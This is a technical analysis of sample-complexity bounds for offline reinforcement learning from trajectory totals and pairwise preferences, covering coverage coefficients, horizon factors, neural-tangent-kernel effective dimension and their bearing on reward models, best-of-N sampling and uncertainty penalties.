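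If the first log pooled data from two deterministic policies, adding the policy's identity to the state would restore the Markov property. But this would not help the learner, because the log would then contain no example of b from the policy that plays a, so C_sa would be infinite.

The inequalities still hold for pooled data if one of the policies covers the target well by itself. If that policy supplied a fraction w of the trajectories, the coefficient becomes its own C_sa divided by w, because the variance of e(τ) over the whole log is at least w times the variance within that policy's share. For example, a coin-flip policy with a C_sa of 2 that supplied 10% of the log would give an effective coefficient of 20.

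The variance inequality also improves the guarantee for the 2023 algorithm FREEHAND without changing the algorithm. If both trajectories in each pair come from the same Markov policy, and every candidate reward is a sum over steps, FREEHAND's coverage coefficient is at most √(H·C_sa/2). For ten coin-flip steps, this limit is 3.2, compared with 32 from trajectory coverage. In the earlier example with a million candidate rewards and 10,000 comparisons, the bound in FREEHAND's guarantee falls from 6.7 to 0.66.

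### OPAC

OPAC, the algorithm of Ren and Xie, replaces FREEHAND's transition models with a critic f, which estimates the future reward after each action. Each trajectory carries one noisy label between 0 and H whose expected value is the total reward. In each of K rounds, OPAC chooses a critic f and a step reward r to minimise the sum of three terms:

- the amount by which f rates the current policy's actions above the logged ones;
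- β times the Bellman error, which measures how far f(s, a) is from r(s, a) plus the critic's value of the next state;
- β times the squared error of the totals that r predicts.

The first term makes OPAC pessimistic. Among critics and rewards that fit the logged data about equally well, OPAC picks the ones least favourable to the current policy. It then multiplies the probability of each action by exp(f/η), for a fixed η, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The final policy picks one of the K policies at random at the start of each episode.

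If the function classes are exact and K is at least n, the suboptimality is of order H²·√(C_sa/n), ignoring logarithms, and C_sa concerns only the best policy. This bound has a better dependence on H than the H^(3/2) bound of Jia and colleagues once both use the same reward scale. In OPAC's setting each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so totals go up to H, and on that scale the earlier pessimistic bound becomes H^(5/2)·√(C_sa/n). For 20 steps, C_sa = 2 and an error of 10% of the total reward range, the earlier bound gives a requirement of 1.6 million trajectories and OPAC's gives 80,000, before constants and logarithms.

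### The H⁴/ε² lower bound

Ren and Xie also prove that for long horizons and n ≥ 64H² trajectories, every algorithm has a suboptimality of at least order H²/√n on some problem with deterministic transitions and C_sa ≤ 2. Reaching a suboptimality of ε can therefore require on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories.

The hard problems have one state per step and two actions, one of which gives reward (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2. The logged actions are chosen uniformly at random. Each trajectory's label is H with probability equal to its total reward divided by H, and 0 otherwise. Changing one action shifts that probability by only Δ/H, so identifying the better action at all H steps takes about H²/Δ² trajectories. With n trajectories and Δ of order H/√n, the learner gets a constant fraction of the actions wrong, and its value falls short of the optimum by about H·Δ, or H²/√n.

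The known lower bound for logs with step rewards is H³/ε². The extra factor of H comes partly from compressing H rewards into one label, which Ren and Xie give as the only cause, and partly from noise in the label. A label of 0 or H has a variance of about H²/4, which is close to the maximum for that range. If the label were the sum of H independent rewards of 0 or 1, its variance would be at most H/4, and the same calculation would give H³/ε². But preference labels are single bits, so the noisy case is probably the better guide to them.

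They describe the upper and lower bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, but one of those factors is the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. The hard problems need up to 2^H candidates, so this logarithm is proportional to H, and OPAC's bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of at least √H. On these problems, least squares on the totals combined with the sharper inequality reaches H²/√n.

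### The preference version

For comparisons, Ren and Xie replace the squared error on totals with the Bradley–Terry loss. The probability of preferring τ¹ is σ(γ(R(τ¹) − R(τ²))), where γ sets how sharply annotators distinguish totals. With exact function classes and enough rounds, Theorem 3 bounds the suboptimality, up to logarithms, by

√(1 + 1/α_C) · [H²·√(C_sa/n) + √(c_C·H·C_sa/n)].

The constants are as follows:

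- α_C = γ²/(2κ), where κ = 2 + e^(γH) + e^(−γH) is the link constant on this range.
- c_C = 2b_C + (8/3)γH.
- b_C compares pairs of preference probabilities p and q, both between 1/(1 + e^(γH)) and one minus that value. It is the largest ratio of the mean squared log-likelihood ratio to the mean log-likelihood ratio, with labels drawn from p.

At γ = 1 and H = 10, c_C is about 47, but 1/α_C is about 44,000, so the factor in front is 210. With C_sa = 2, reducing the error to 1 on a range of 10 would take about 1.3 billion comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Even so, the bound grows with √κ, while FREEHAND's grows with κ.

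Ren and Xie treat α_C and c_C as fixed properties of the comparison model, though at a fixed γ they depend on H. If γ = 1/H instead, κ stays at 5.1 at any horizon, but 1/α_C is about 10H² and the bound becomes roughly 3.2·H³·√(C_sa/n). The extra factor of H arises because the algorithm gives the Bellman error and the preference loss the same weight β, and it seems avoidable. With separate weights, the same proof would give H²·√(C_sa/n) plus a term of order √(c_C·H·C_sa/(α_C·n)), for a total again of order H².

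### When outcomes are not sums

Single-step coverage is no longer enough if a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds. For such all-success outcomes, Ren and Xie construct problems with deterministic transitions and C_sa ≤ 2 where any learner's worst-case expected suboptimality is at least

¼·(1 − n·2^(1−H)).

Getting below 1/8 takes at least 2^(H−2) trajectories, which is 262,144 for 20 steps and 268 million for 30. The difficulty is the same as when one particular trajectory earns a bonus, except that here labeling each step would reveal the right actions almost immediately.

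They point out that training on step-by-step checks of mathematical reasoning effectively uses an all-success rule. An annotator who rejects an answer for a single mistake would be applying much the same rule, and an additive reward would describe that annotator poorly.

For some other ways of combining step rewards, they prove a polynomial bound that depends on two further coefficients. One is the squared difference between two candidate reward functions' step rewards, divided by the squared difference between their predicted outcomes on the logged data. This coefficient can be exponential in the number of steps H. Suppose one of two actions is right at each step, a trajectory succeeds only if every action is right, and the logged actions are chosen uniformly at random. Two candidates that disagree about one step then predict different outcomes on only two of the 2^H trajectories, so the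 coefficient is at least 2^(H−1). For an ordinary sum it can be infinite, because moving reward from one step to the next doesn't change any total. The general theorem therefore does not include the result for sums as a special case.

### Would a wide network satisfy the assumptions?

Both papers assume finite function classes, a class R that contains the true reward, and a learner that minimises its loss exactly. Neither analyses gradient descent.

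A wide network comes fairly close to meeting the requirements for the reward. With a linearised network, fitting totals or comparisons is a convex problem that gradient descent can solve, and a covering number (the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class) can replace |R|. But the lemma concerns the average error over all trajectories the behaviour policy could produce, not just the logged ones, so one also has to assume that the reward fits the kernel between the logged points. If the best available network misses the logged totals by ε_R in root mean square, the sharper inequality adds roughly √(H·C_sa)·ε_R to the error.

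OPAC's critic also requires a condition called Bellman completeness. For every policy, candidate reward and critic, the class F must approximately contain the function r(s, a) plus the critic's expected value at the next state. This condition depends on the environment's transitions, and making the network wider does not guarantee it.

A very flexible network can also make OPAC's correction for random transitions fail. The Bellman error subtracts the smallest squared error that any critic in F could achieve, which removes the noise in the next state. If some critic can fit all the logged targets exactly, the subtracted term is zero and the noise stays in the loss. A penalty on ‖W − W₀‖² would prevent exact fitting, but one would then have to show that the penalised networks still satisfy completeness.

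Linearisation does help with the number of policies, whose logarithm is also hidden in OPAC's bound. Each policy depends on the sum of all earlier critics, so K rounds with a general critic class F could produce up to |F|^K policies. The logarithm would then grow in proportion to K, and because the theorem requires K to be at least n, the bound would not shrink with more data. If the critics are linear in d fixed features, their sum is linear too, and the logarithm grows only as d·log K. For a wide network, a usable bound would need an effective dimension in place of d.

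## How coverage, horizon and effective dimension combine in one bound

Two analyses bound multi-step offline learning in terms of an effective dimension, but neither uses comparisons. VIPeR (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2023) learns from logs with a reward at every step. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced PARTED, which learns from only the total reward of each trajectory.

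The table compares their bounds with the main earlier ones. Each bound is roughly the product of the coverage, horizon and complexity entries, divided by √n, where n is the number of logged trajectories or comparisons. Bounds for comparison data also contain κ or a similar constant.

| Work | Data and feedback | Coverage | Power of H | Complexity | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuraLCB | Fixed log, one reward per decision | C | H = 1 | √d̃ as printed, probably d̃ once corrected | One gradient step per record |
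| Nguyen-Tang and Arora | Fixed log, reward at every step | C_sa | 5/2 | d̃ | Gradient descent |
| Xu and colleagues | Fixed log, total rewards | Uniform over all features | 2 | d̃ | Exact minimum |
| Verma and colleagues | Chosen online, pairs of actions | Not needed | H = 1 | d̃ | Gradient descent to convergence |
| Zhu and colleagues | Fixed log, pairs of actions or trajectories | Feature-based | Only through κ | √d | Exact maximum likelihood |
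| Zhan and colleagues | Fixed log, pairs of trajectories | C_r, at most √C_tr | Only through κ, if transitions are known | √(log bracketing number) | Exact max–min |
| Jia and colleagues | Fixed log, totals or pairs | √C_sa | 3/2, for totals up to 1 | √(log class size) | Exact minimum |
| Ren and Xie | Fixed log, totals or pairs | √C_sa | 2, for totals up to H | √(log class size) | Exact minimum |

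No row combines a fixed log, trajectory comparisons and an effective dimension.

### Where the factors in VIPeR and PARTED come from

VIPeR works backwards from the last step. At each step it trains M networks to predict the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, adding fresh Gaussian noise to each network's training targets, and uses the lowest of the M predictions. The noise is about as large as the statistical uncertainty, so each network has at least roughly a 16% chance of not overestimating the true value. The chance that all M networks overestimate it is then at most about 0.84^M. With 100 state-action pairs, 20 steps and 95% confidence, the formula for M gives 71. Using the lowest prediction makes the learner pessimistic without inverting a matrix that has a row for every weight.

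The resulting bound is C_sa·H^(5/2)·d̃/√n. One factor of H comes from adding up the errors of H steps, and another from the size of the values, which can reach H. The remaining √H comes from splitting the logged data into H parts and training each step's networks on only n/H trajectories. The split keeps the value estimates for the next step independent of the data for the current one. Without the split, the proof would need a covering number for all the value functions the algorithm could produce. For kernels whose eigenvalues decay slowly, the logarithm of that number can grow as a power of n.

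The effective dimension contributes one √d̃ through the confidence radius and another through the average margin. C_sa enters linearly because the proof switches from the target policy to the logged data before applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For independent episodes, applying Cauchy–Schwarz first would give √C_sa.

PARTED fits a reward network for each step by least squares, so that the predicted rewards add up to the observed totals. It then runs pessimistic value iteration with a penalty for errors in both the rewards and the transitions. Its bound is d̃·H²/√n, with d̃ computed from its own kernel matrix. Nguyen-Tang and Arora point out that the bound relies on three assumptions VIPeR avoids: independent trajectories, data that explore every feature direction, and a kernel with finitely many nonzero eigenvalues. The NTK of a ReLU network does not satisfy the third assumption.

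Assuming that the data cover every direction is also a strong assumption when the log contains only total rewards. If the features at two steps can each express a constant, adding a constant to the reward at one step and subtracting it at the other leaves every total unchanged, so no log of totals covers that direction.

### A conditional bound for trajectory comparisons

Combining arguments from these papers suggests what an offline NTK bound for trajectory comparisons would look like. The derivation below appears in none of them and depends on several unproved steps.

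Suppose one network scores every step and a trajectory's score is the sum of its step scores. Let φ(τ) be the sum of the network's scaled gradients at W₀ along the trajectory. Comparison i has the gradient-difference feature zᵢ = φ(τᵢ¹) − φ(τᵢ²), and the covariance matrix is V = κλI + Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ. The pairs are independent, with the first trajectory drawn from μ₀ and the second from μ₁. The average of φ(τ) is φ̄_π under a policy π and φ̄_ref under μ₁.

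1. Assume that the confidence bound of Verma and colleagues extends to summed scores. The estimated advantage of any policy π over μ₁ is then wrong by at most β‖φ̄_π − φ̄_ref‖_{V⁻¹}, where β is of order κ√d̃.
2. The learner picks the policy with the highest estimated advantage after subtracting this margin. By the usual pessimism argument, its suboptimality is at most 2β‖φ̄_π* − φ̄_ref‖_{V⁻¹}.
3. By Jensen's inequality and the definition of C_tr, the squared norm in step 2 is at most C_tr times the mean of ‖z‖²_{V⁻¹} over fresh pairs from the logging distributions.
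4. The log-determinant argument from the NeuraLCB proof bounds that mean by order d̃/n.

The uncertainty about the target policy is therefore of order √(C_tr·d̃/n), and multiplying by β gives

suboptimality ≲ κ·d̃·√(C_tr/n) + linearisation error + transition error.

The linearisation error can be H times as large for a trajectory as for a single decision, because H network outputs are summed over each trajectory. The transition error is zero if the learner knows the transitions. Otherwise, one could use the transition term from FREEHAND's bound.

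Several parts of this derivation still need a proof:

- **Representation.** A policy's average involves trajectories outside the log, so the proof would have to allow for approximation error, as Du and colleagues do.
- **Training.** VIPeR's analysis of gradient descent compares the network with a linear model under squared loss. The corresponding result would have to cover logistic loss on sums of H outputs, with a width that depends on both n and H.
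- **Link constant.** The constant κ must cover the reward differences that the trained network predicts as well as the true ones.
- **Planning.** The margin depends on the policy's average features over whole trajectories. It does not split into one penalty per step, so ordinary dynamic programming cannot optimise it. PARTED does use a penalty for each step, but then the log must identify the individual step rewards.
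- **Transitions.** FREEHAND's transition term assumes exact maximum likelihood and a search over all plausible models. A neural version would need its own training guarantee.

The linear algebra in steps 3 and 4 is standard, and the pessimism argument carries over from the linear analysis of Zhu and colleagues. The gaps in training and planning look the hardest to close.

### FREEHAND and the extra √d̃

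With known transitions, FREEHAND's bound is of order κ·√(C_tr·log N_G/n) in the worst case. If log N_G is about as large as d̃, this bound is smaller than the assembled bound by a factor of √d̃, or about 7 for d̃ = 50. But the learner has to solve FREEHAND's max–min problem, which is computationally hard.

For a linearised network, the trade may be less severe. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the weights, so FREEHAND's confidence set is convex. A policy's expected reward is linear in the weights and linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. If the transitions are known and there are few enough states to enumerate, the max–min problem is therefore a convex–concave game that standard methods can solve. The problem remains hard when the state space is huge, as it is for text.

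The extra √d̃ also seems avoidable without FREEHAND. Step 4 bounds the uncertainty summed over all feature directions, but φ̄_π* − φ̄_ref is a single vector, so a bound on the worst direction is enough. For independent pairs and a λ large enough relative to the feature lengths, a matrix concentration inequality shows that V is at least n/2 times the expected value of zzᵀ in every direction. The squared norm is then at most 2C_tr/n, and the total becomes κ·√(C_tr·d̃/n). This argument cannot remove a √d̃ from VIPeR's bound, because VIPeR applies a separate pessimism margin to each state and action, and these margins do not cancel when averaged.

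Whether log N_G is comparable to d̃ depends on how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues decay. Take G to be all functions whose norm under the kernel is below some limit:

- If only r eigenvalues are nonzero, both quantities are of order r, up to logarithms. This agrees with the bracketing bound that Zhan and colleagues prove for linear rewards.
- If the eigenvalues decay exponentially, both grow only as powers of log n.
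- If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α) with α > 1, d̃ can grow as n^(1/α), while log N_G at the theorem's resolution of 1/n grows as n^(2/α), the square of d̃.

In the polynomial case, FREEHAND loses its advantage because √(n^(2/α)/n) equals d̃/√n. Coarser brackets would improve the bound. A resolution of ε adds about nε to the size of the confidence set, and balancing this term against the log bracketing number replaces n^(2/α) with n^(2/(α+2)). The bound then shrinks as n grows for every α, though more slowly than 1/√n.

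### Three ways the horizon enters

If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, values can be as large as H, which accounts for one factor of H in VIPeR's bound. Dividing all rewards by H removes that factor, but it also divides the acceptable error by H, so the learner needs just as many episodes. The scale of the rewards matters more when the data are comparisons, because it also determines κ.

The horizon can also increase the effective dimension, depending on whether the steps share a network. If they share one, the kernel between two trajectories with state-action pairs x₁, …, x_H and x′₁, …, x′_H is the sum of k(x_s, x′_t) over all H² pairs of steps. If each step has its own network, the kernel is the sum of k(x_t, x′_t) over the H matching steps.

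If the features of single steps span r directions, trajectory features from a shared network also span at most r, because they are sums of the step features. If each step has its own network, its features occupy a separate block of coordinates, so the trajectory features can span up to H·r directions. For r = 10 and H = 20, that is 200 directions instead of 10. A bound proportional to d̃ could grow by a factor of 20, and one proportional to √d̃ by about 4.5.

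PARTED uses a separate network for each step. For MDPs with linear structure and d features, Xu and colleagues obtain a bound of d·H³/√n, which they note matches their neural bound when the effective dimension is d·H. One of the three factors of H therefore comes from the dimension. A shared network avoids this factor if the same reward function applies at every step. A shared network can also take the step number as an input, although r may then grow.

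When all steps share a network, the trajectory feature is the sum of the step features. If each step feature has norm at most 1, the sum can have norm up to H, and the kernel's eigenvalues can grow by a factor of up to H². For a fixed number of directions, this increases the log-determinant by at most a constant multiple of log H.

Of the three factors, coverage can loosen the bound the most, since C_tr can be as large as C_sa^H. The inequality that Ren and Xie use for single-step coverage avoids this exponential dependence on H when one Markov policy generated both trajectories in every pair and rewards add up over steps. For any fixed direction u, the projection ⟨u, φ(τ)⟩ is also a sum over steps, so the inequality applies to it. Taking the worst direction lets H·C_sa/2 replace C_tr in the combined bound, which becomes κ·d̃·√(H·C_sa/n) up to a constant.

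This substitution requires the margin to be taken on average features. A separate margin for each trajectory would involve the norm of φ(τ¹) − φ(τ²), which is not a sum over steps, so the inequality would not apply. Adding matrix concentration improves the bound to κ·√(H·C_sa·d̃/n). The single-step version still has the same unproved steps, and data pooled from several policies would need the same adjustments as in Jia and colleagues' result.

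### How large the effective dimension can get

Like NeuralUCB's bound on regret per round, an offline bound proportional to d̃/√n shrinks only if d̃ grows more slowly than √n.

For a two-layer ReLU network with d-dimensional inputs, Nguyen-Tang and Arora give a worst case of d̃ ≲ K′^((d+1)/(2d)), where K′ = n/H is the number of trajectories available for each step. The exponent is slightly above 1/2, so d̃/√K′ grows as K′^(1/(2d)), and VIPeR's bound would slowly get looser with more data. For d = 20, ten times as much data would increase it by about 6%. A bound proportional to √(d̃/K′) would still shrink as K′ grows.

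Their calculation appears to understate the worst case considerably. It takes the i-th eigenvalue of the kernel to be proportional to i^(−d), but on the unit sphere k^(−d) is the size of the eigenvalue for spherical harmonics of degree k, and there are about k^(d−2) independent harmonics of that degree. Counting each harmonic separately makes the i-th eigenvalue proportional to i^(−d/(d−1)), which decays much more slowly. Data spread evenly over the sphere then give a d̃ of order n^((d−1)/d), up to logarithms.

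| Growth of d̃, for d = 20 | d̃/√n | √(d̃/n) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (finitely many directions) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| n^(21/40) (printed worst case) | n^(1/40) | n^(−19/80) |
| n^(19/20) (counting every harmonic) | n^(9/20) | n^(−1/40) |

In the last row, a bound linear in d̃ grows almost as fast as √n. The √d̃ version shrinks, but halving it takes 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as much data.

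If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α), a bound linear in d̃ shrinks only for α > 2. The ReLU kernel on evenly spread data has α = d/(d−1), which is below 2 for every d above 2, so VIPeR's guarantee is useful only when the logged data are concentrated in relatively few kernel directions. Nguyen-Tang and Arora say that d̃ can be much smaller than the worst case in practice. This is plausible for structured data, but the theorem does not imply it, so one would have to compute d̃ on the actual log, ideally at several values of n to see how fast it grows.

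### A numerical example

Suppose C_sa = 5, H = 20, d̃ = 50 and the log contains a million episodes. VIPeR's leading term is then

5 × 20^(5/2) × 50 / √1,000,000 ≈ 447,

while the maximum return is 20. Reducing this term to 2, or 10% of the range, would take about 50 billion episodes. The constants and logarithms make matters worse. With 100 state-action pairs, 95% confidence and a reward-norm bound B of 1, the main term of the printed theorem comes to about 95,000. One of the theorem's width conditions also requires around 8 × 10⁵⁰ hidden units, if its unspecified constant is 1.

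We compare the other bounds by dividing each leading term by the largest possible loss, so a value above 1 is vacuous. For preference comparisons, we assume that total rewards lie between 0 and 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, which gives κ ≈ 5.1. The table uses d̃ = 50 throughout, although the algorithms compute d̃ from different kernels.

| Bound | Leading term ÷ largest loss |
|---|---|
| VIPeR as printed | 22 |
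| VIPeR with √C_sa | 10 |
| PARTED, with uniform coverage | 1.0 |
| Assembled bound, C_tr = 5²⁰ | 2.5 million |
| Assembled bound, H·C_sa/2 in place of C_tr | 1.8 |
| The same, with √d̃ instead of d̃ | 0.25 |

Only the last bound, 0.25, is informative, and it depends on more unproved steps than the others. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 6.5 million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. If using separate networks for the 20 steps raised d̃ to 1,000, the bound would rise to 1.1. If total rewards instead ranged from 0 to 20 on the Bradley–Terry scale, κ would be about 490 million and the ratio about 1.2 million.

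## Do the bounds fit reward models trained on logged human preferences?

None of the bounds covers reward models as developers train and use them. The bounds come closest in a rather narrow case, where a developer collects comparisons of its own model's responses and then uses the reward model only to pick the best of a few new samples. Coverage is then bounded however long the responses are, and the combined bound is informative if the effective dimension is around 50. But nobody seems to have measured the effective dimension of a reward model.

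### The reward fit as a contextual bandit

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design. The reward model starts as a pretrained language model, typically one already fine-tuned on example answers, and an extra linear layer turns its last-layer embedding into a score. Each record in the log holds a prompt, two responses and the annotator's choice. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on the difference between the two scores. *RewardUQ* (2026) also describes this loss as standard. The developer then either trains a language model to produce high-scoring responses, or samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

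Fitting the reward model is therefore an offline contextual bandit problem with comparisons, where the actions are whole responses and H = 1. This removes some of the difficulties with trajectories, but coverage is just as hard. The network produces one score per response, so linearisation errors don't add up over steps. There are no transitions to estimate, because appending a token to a text has only one possible result. The confidence bound of Verma and colleagues already applies to pairs of single actions.

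### Coverage in token sequences

Treating each token as an action does not help, because C_sa equals C_tr when the state is all the text so far. Replacing C_tr with H·C_sa/2, which helped with coin-flip trajectories, makes the bound worse here, since H·C_sa/2 is 100 times C_tr for a 200-token response. With a coarser state, such as the last few sentences, the inequality could fail, because a language model's next token can depend on anything earlier in the text and the logging policy would no longer be Markov in that state.

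C_tr is the density ratio for the worst response, but the proofs can often use an average instead. Let C_avg be the average density ratio over the target policy's responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage this way. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average reward error under the target policy is at most √C_avg times the root-mean-square error on the logged data.

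The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose the logging model picks between two tokens with equal probability at each of 200 steps, and the target policy picks one of them with probability 0.525. The largest ratio is 1.05 per token, which again compounds to about 17,000. The average ratio is 1.0025 per token, which compounds to 1.65.

C_avg therefore stays manageable under slight changes to every token, but not under large ones. It is at least e^K, where K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the target policy from the logging model. Reinforcement learning on a reward model usually penalises this measure of drift. At a divergence of 3, C_avg is at least 20, and at 10 it is at least 22,000.

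A small divergence from the starting model does not guarantee good coverage either, because the log may contain other models' responses. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, point out that developers often reuse such comparisons. They construct bandits with three choices in which the best choice makes up more than half the log and a bad one is so rare that a single comparison can decide its rank. With a probability of at least about 10%, DPO and two of its variants then lose more than 0.15 on a reward range of 1. This happens for logs of any size, even though the best available policy has a bounded KL divergence from the starting model.

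### Picking the best of N samples

In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. A response of probability p appears among the N samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses to bound the KL divergence. This probability is at most Np, so if the sampling model also produced the log, C is at most N for responses of any length and for any reward model.

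*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that, when ties are negligible, the exact ratio is N·P^(N−1), where P is the share of the model's responses that score no higher than the given response. Averaging this ratio gives C_avg = N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2, which agrees with a bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). For N = 16, C_avg is 8.3.

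Because the limit applies to every way of scoring the samples, a guarantee doesn't need pessimism. Let e be the true reward minus the fitted reward. Suppose that, among the same N samples, y* has the highest true reward and ŷ the highest fitted reward. Since ŷ has at least as high a fitted reward as y*, the loss from choosing it is at most e(y*) − e(ŷ). Each of the two choices has an average coverage of at most N²/(2N − 1), so the expected loss is at most

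2·√((C_avg − 1)·Var(e)),

where the variance is over the model's ordinary responses to the prompt. For N = 16, that is 5.4 standard deviations of the error.

The dependence on √N is not just an artefact of this argument, because Huang and colleagues construct problems in which best-of-N selection loses at least order √(N·ε²), ignoring logarithms, where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary responses. More samples can therefore make the result worse. They also prove that, for any C_avg from 16 up to its largest possible value, every algorithm loses at least ¼·√(C_avg·ε²) on some problem.

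Their pessimistic alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, matches that lower bound up to a constant. It calculates a cutoff from the fitted rewards. It then samples each response with probability proportional to the base model's probability times the amount by which the fitted reward exceeds the cutoff. With the right amount of regularisation, its guarantee does not get worse as N grows. But Huang and colleagues take the reward model as given, so the number of comparisons affects their bounds only through ε².

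The limit on coverage is looser if the log mixes responses from several models. If the sampling model supplied a fraction w of the logged responses, C is at most N/w, or 160 for N = 16 and w = 0.1. If it supplied none, C also includes the ratio of two different models' probabilities for a whole response, which compounds with length.

### A bound for 160,000 comparisons

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on two datasets. One of them, Anthropic's public HH dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, has roughly 160,000 training comparisons. We can make the favourable assumptions that the sampling model generated all of the responses and that Bradley–Terry holds. If annotators also agree at most 95% of the time, even on the most unequal pair, then κ is 21 and rewards have a range of 2.9.

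For a linearised network, the error in fitted reward differences is of order κ√(d̃/n), where n is the number of comparisons. Combining this with the best-of-N argument gives κ·√(C_avg·d̃/n), which is the more optimistic version of the assembled bound with H = 1. The table ignores constants and logarithms and divides this bound by the reward range, so a value above 1 is vacuous.

| d̃ | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 512 |
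|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 1.6 | 9.0 |

If true rewards were spread evenly over their range, choosing the best of 16 samples by true reward would gain 0.44 over a random sample. With d̃ = 50, choosing by the fitted reward would gain at least 0.08, if we take the leading term literally. For the best of 4, the gains would be 0.30 by true reward and at least 0.11 by fitted reward. With d̃ = 1,000, the bound guarantees no gain in either case. The bound is also sensitive to how lopsided preferences can get, and every entry triples if agreement on the most unequal pair is 99% instead of 95%.

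Two gaps in the assembled bound disappear in this case because there is no transition error and choosing among N samples requires no planning. The gaps about representation and the link constant remain.

### One reward for many annotators

Preference logs pool the judgements of many people, and the pooled judgements may not follow a Bradley–Terry model even if each person's do. Suppose half the annotators assign rewards of 6, 3 and 0 to responses A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent. Overall, annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C equally often. A single Bradley–Terry reward that fits those two rates predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time, but the actual rate is 75%. More data would not remove this misfit, and it is unclear which "true reward" a suboptimality bound should refer to.

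A richer network doesn't necessarily give a better reward model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into the loss from information its embedding discards and the loss from fitting one reward to preferences that no single reward can explain. Under a mild assumption, the lower bounds on the two parts move in opposite directions as the embedding gets richer, and in experiments the total was often lowest at an intermediate embedding size. The NTK proofs assume a network wide enough to represent any reward on the data, which addresses only the first part.

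### The missing effective dimension

There appears to be no published value of d̃ for a reward model. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (Kowsher and Chen, 2026) has the nearest measurement. It computed a kernel for ordinary fine-tuning from the gradient of the output at a single token position. For three language models, the largest of which was LLaMA-3-8B, the kernel's effective rank was between 1.5 and 5.2 at every position and dataset size tested.

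A low effective rank does not guarantee a small d̃. Effective rank is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one, so a single large eigenvalue can make it tiny even when d̃ is not. Suppose 1,000 inputs have gradient features of length 1, with half of each squared length in a direction shared by all inputs and the other half in a direction unique to that input. The largest eigenvalue is then about 500 and the others are 0.5. The effective rank is 2, while d̃ is about 60 at λ = 1.

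Comparisons widen the gap because they use differences between gradients, which cancel the common direction. In the example, 1,000 comparisons of separate pairs give 1,000 eigenvalues of 1. The effective rank rises from 2 to 1,000, and d̃ becomes 100 and keeps growing almost in proportion to the amount of data. We therefore can't use measurements on single inputs to determine which row of the table applies.

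Direct calculations have been much smaller. *Spectral Reach* (2026) explicitly decomposes the kernel of a language model with only 3.8 million parameters, using a single text sample and 40 vocabulary entries.

Freezing the pretrained network and training only the last layer caps d̃. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) calculates uncertainty for a last layer with about 512 parameters. With a layer of that size, 160,000 comparisons, feature differences of length at most 1, and λ = 1, d̃ cannot exceed about 246, so the entry for the best of 16 would be at most about 0.8. This assumes that the true reward is linear in those 512 features.

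With 160,000 comparisons, the width condition of Verma and colleagues would require more than 10⁷² hidden units, which no real network has. Kowsher and Chen did find that weights move little in practice, with a mean drift below 0.011 in every parameter group of LLaMA-3-8B, but small drift alone does not show that the network behaves linearly.

### Uncertainty one can compute

The best argument for the kernel view is that it gives developers a formula for calculating the uncertainty of scores from an existing reward model. The score is a weighted sum of the entries of the last-layer embedding h, so its derivative with respect to those weights is h. The embedding is therefore one block of the NTK's gradient features, and this block is small enough to make matrix inversion feasible.

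Zhang and colleagues use this to penalise uncertain scores. Assuming an infinitely wide network and a positive definite kernel, they bound the error of a score by

b·√(hᵀM⁻¹h) + constant,

where M is λI plus the sum of hhᵀ over every chosen and rejected response in the log. Their algorithm, AdvPO, trains the language model against the worst reward weights in the resulting ellipsoid, and measures its average reward relative to a set of reference responses. This is essentially the pessimism of Zhu and colleagues, with the reference responses in the role of the vector v. The margin depends on the policy's average embedding, so it also works as a computable, feature-based measure of coverage.

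However, M adds up the embeddings of single responses, although a comparison gives information only about the difference between two embeddings. In the earlier example, comparing features (1, 1) with (1, 0) gave no information about the first coordinate of the reward weights. After 1,000 such comparisons with λ = 1, the margin for (1, 0) should therefore still be b, but the formula with M gives 0.03b. The unspecified constant in the theorem would have to be large enough to cover this gap, and AdvPO leaves that constant out of its penalty.

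A version based on differences already exists. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the last-layer Laplace approximation, which treats the reward weights as Gaussian around their fitted value. The inverse covariance is the second derivative of the penalised Bradley–Terry loss. This matrix equals λI plus the sum over comparisons of uuᵀ weighted by the slope of σ, where u is the difference between the two embeddings. It is Bae and Lee's slope-weighted matrix with embeddings in place of gradients.

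*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) reports that, in best-of-N sampling, a Laplace approximation over small adapter weights reduced overoptimisation, where the score rises while true quality falls. *RewardUQ* compares several such methods with ensembles and finds that the model's size and starting weights affect performance most, so the choice of uncertainty formula may matter less.

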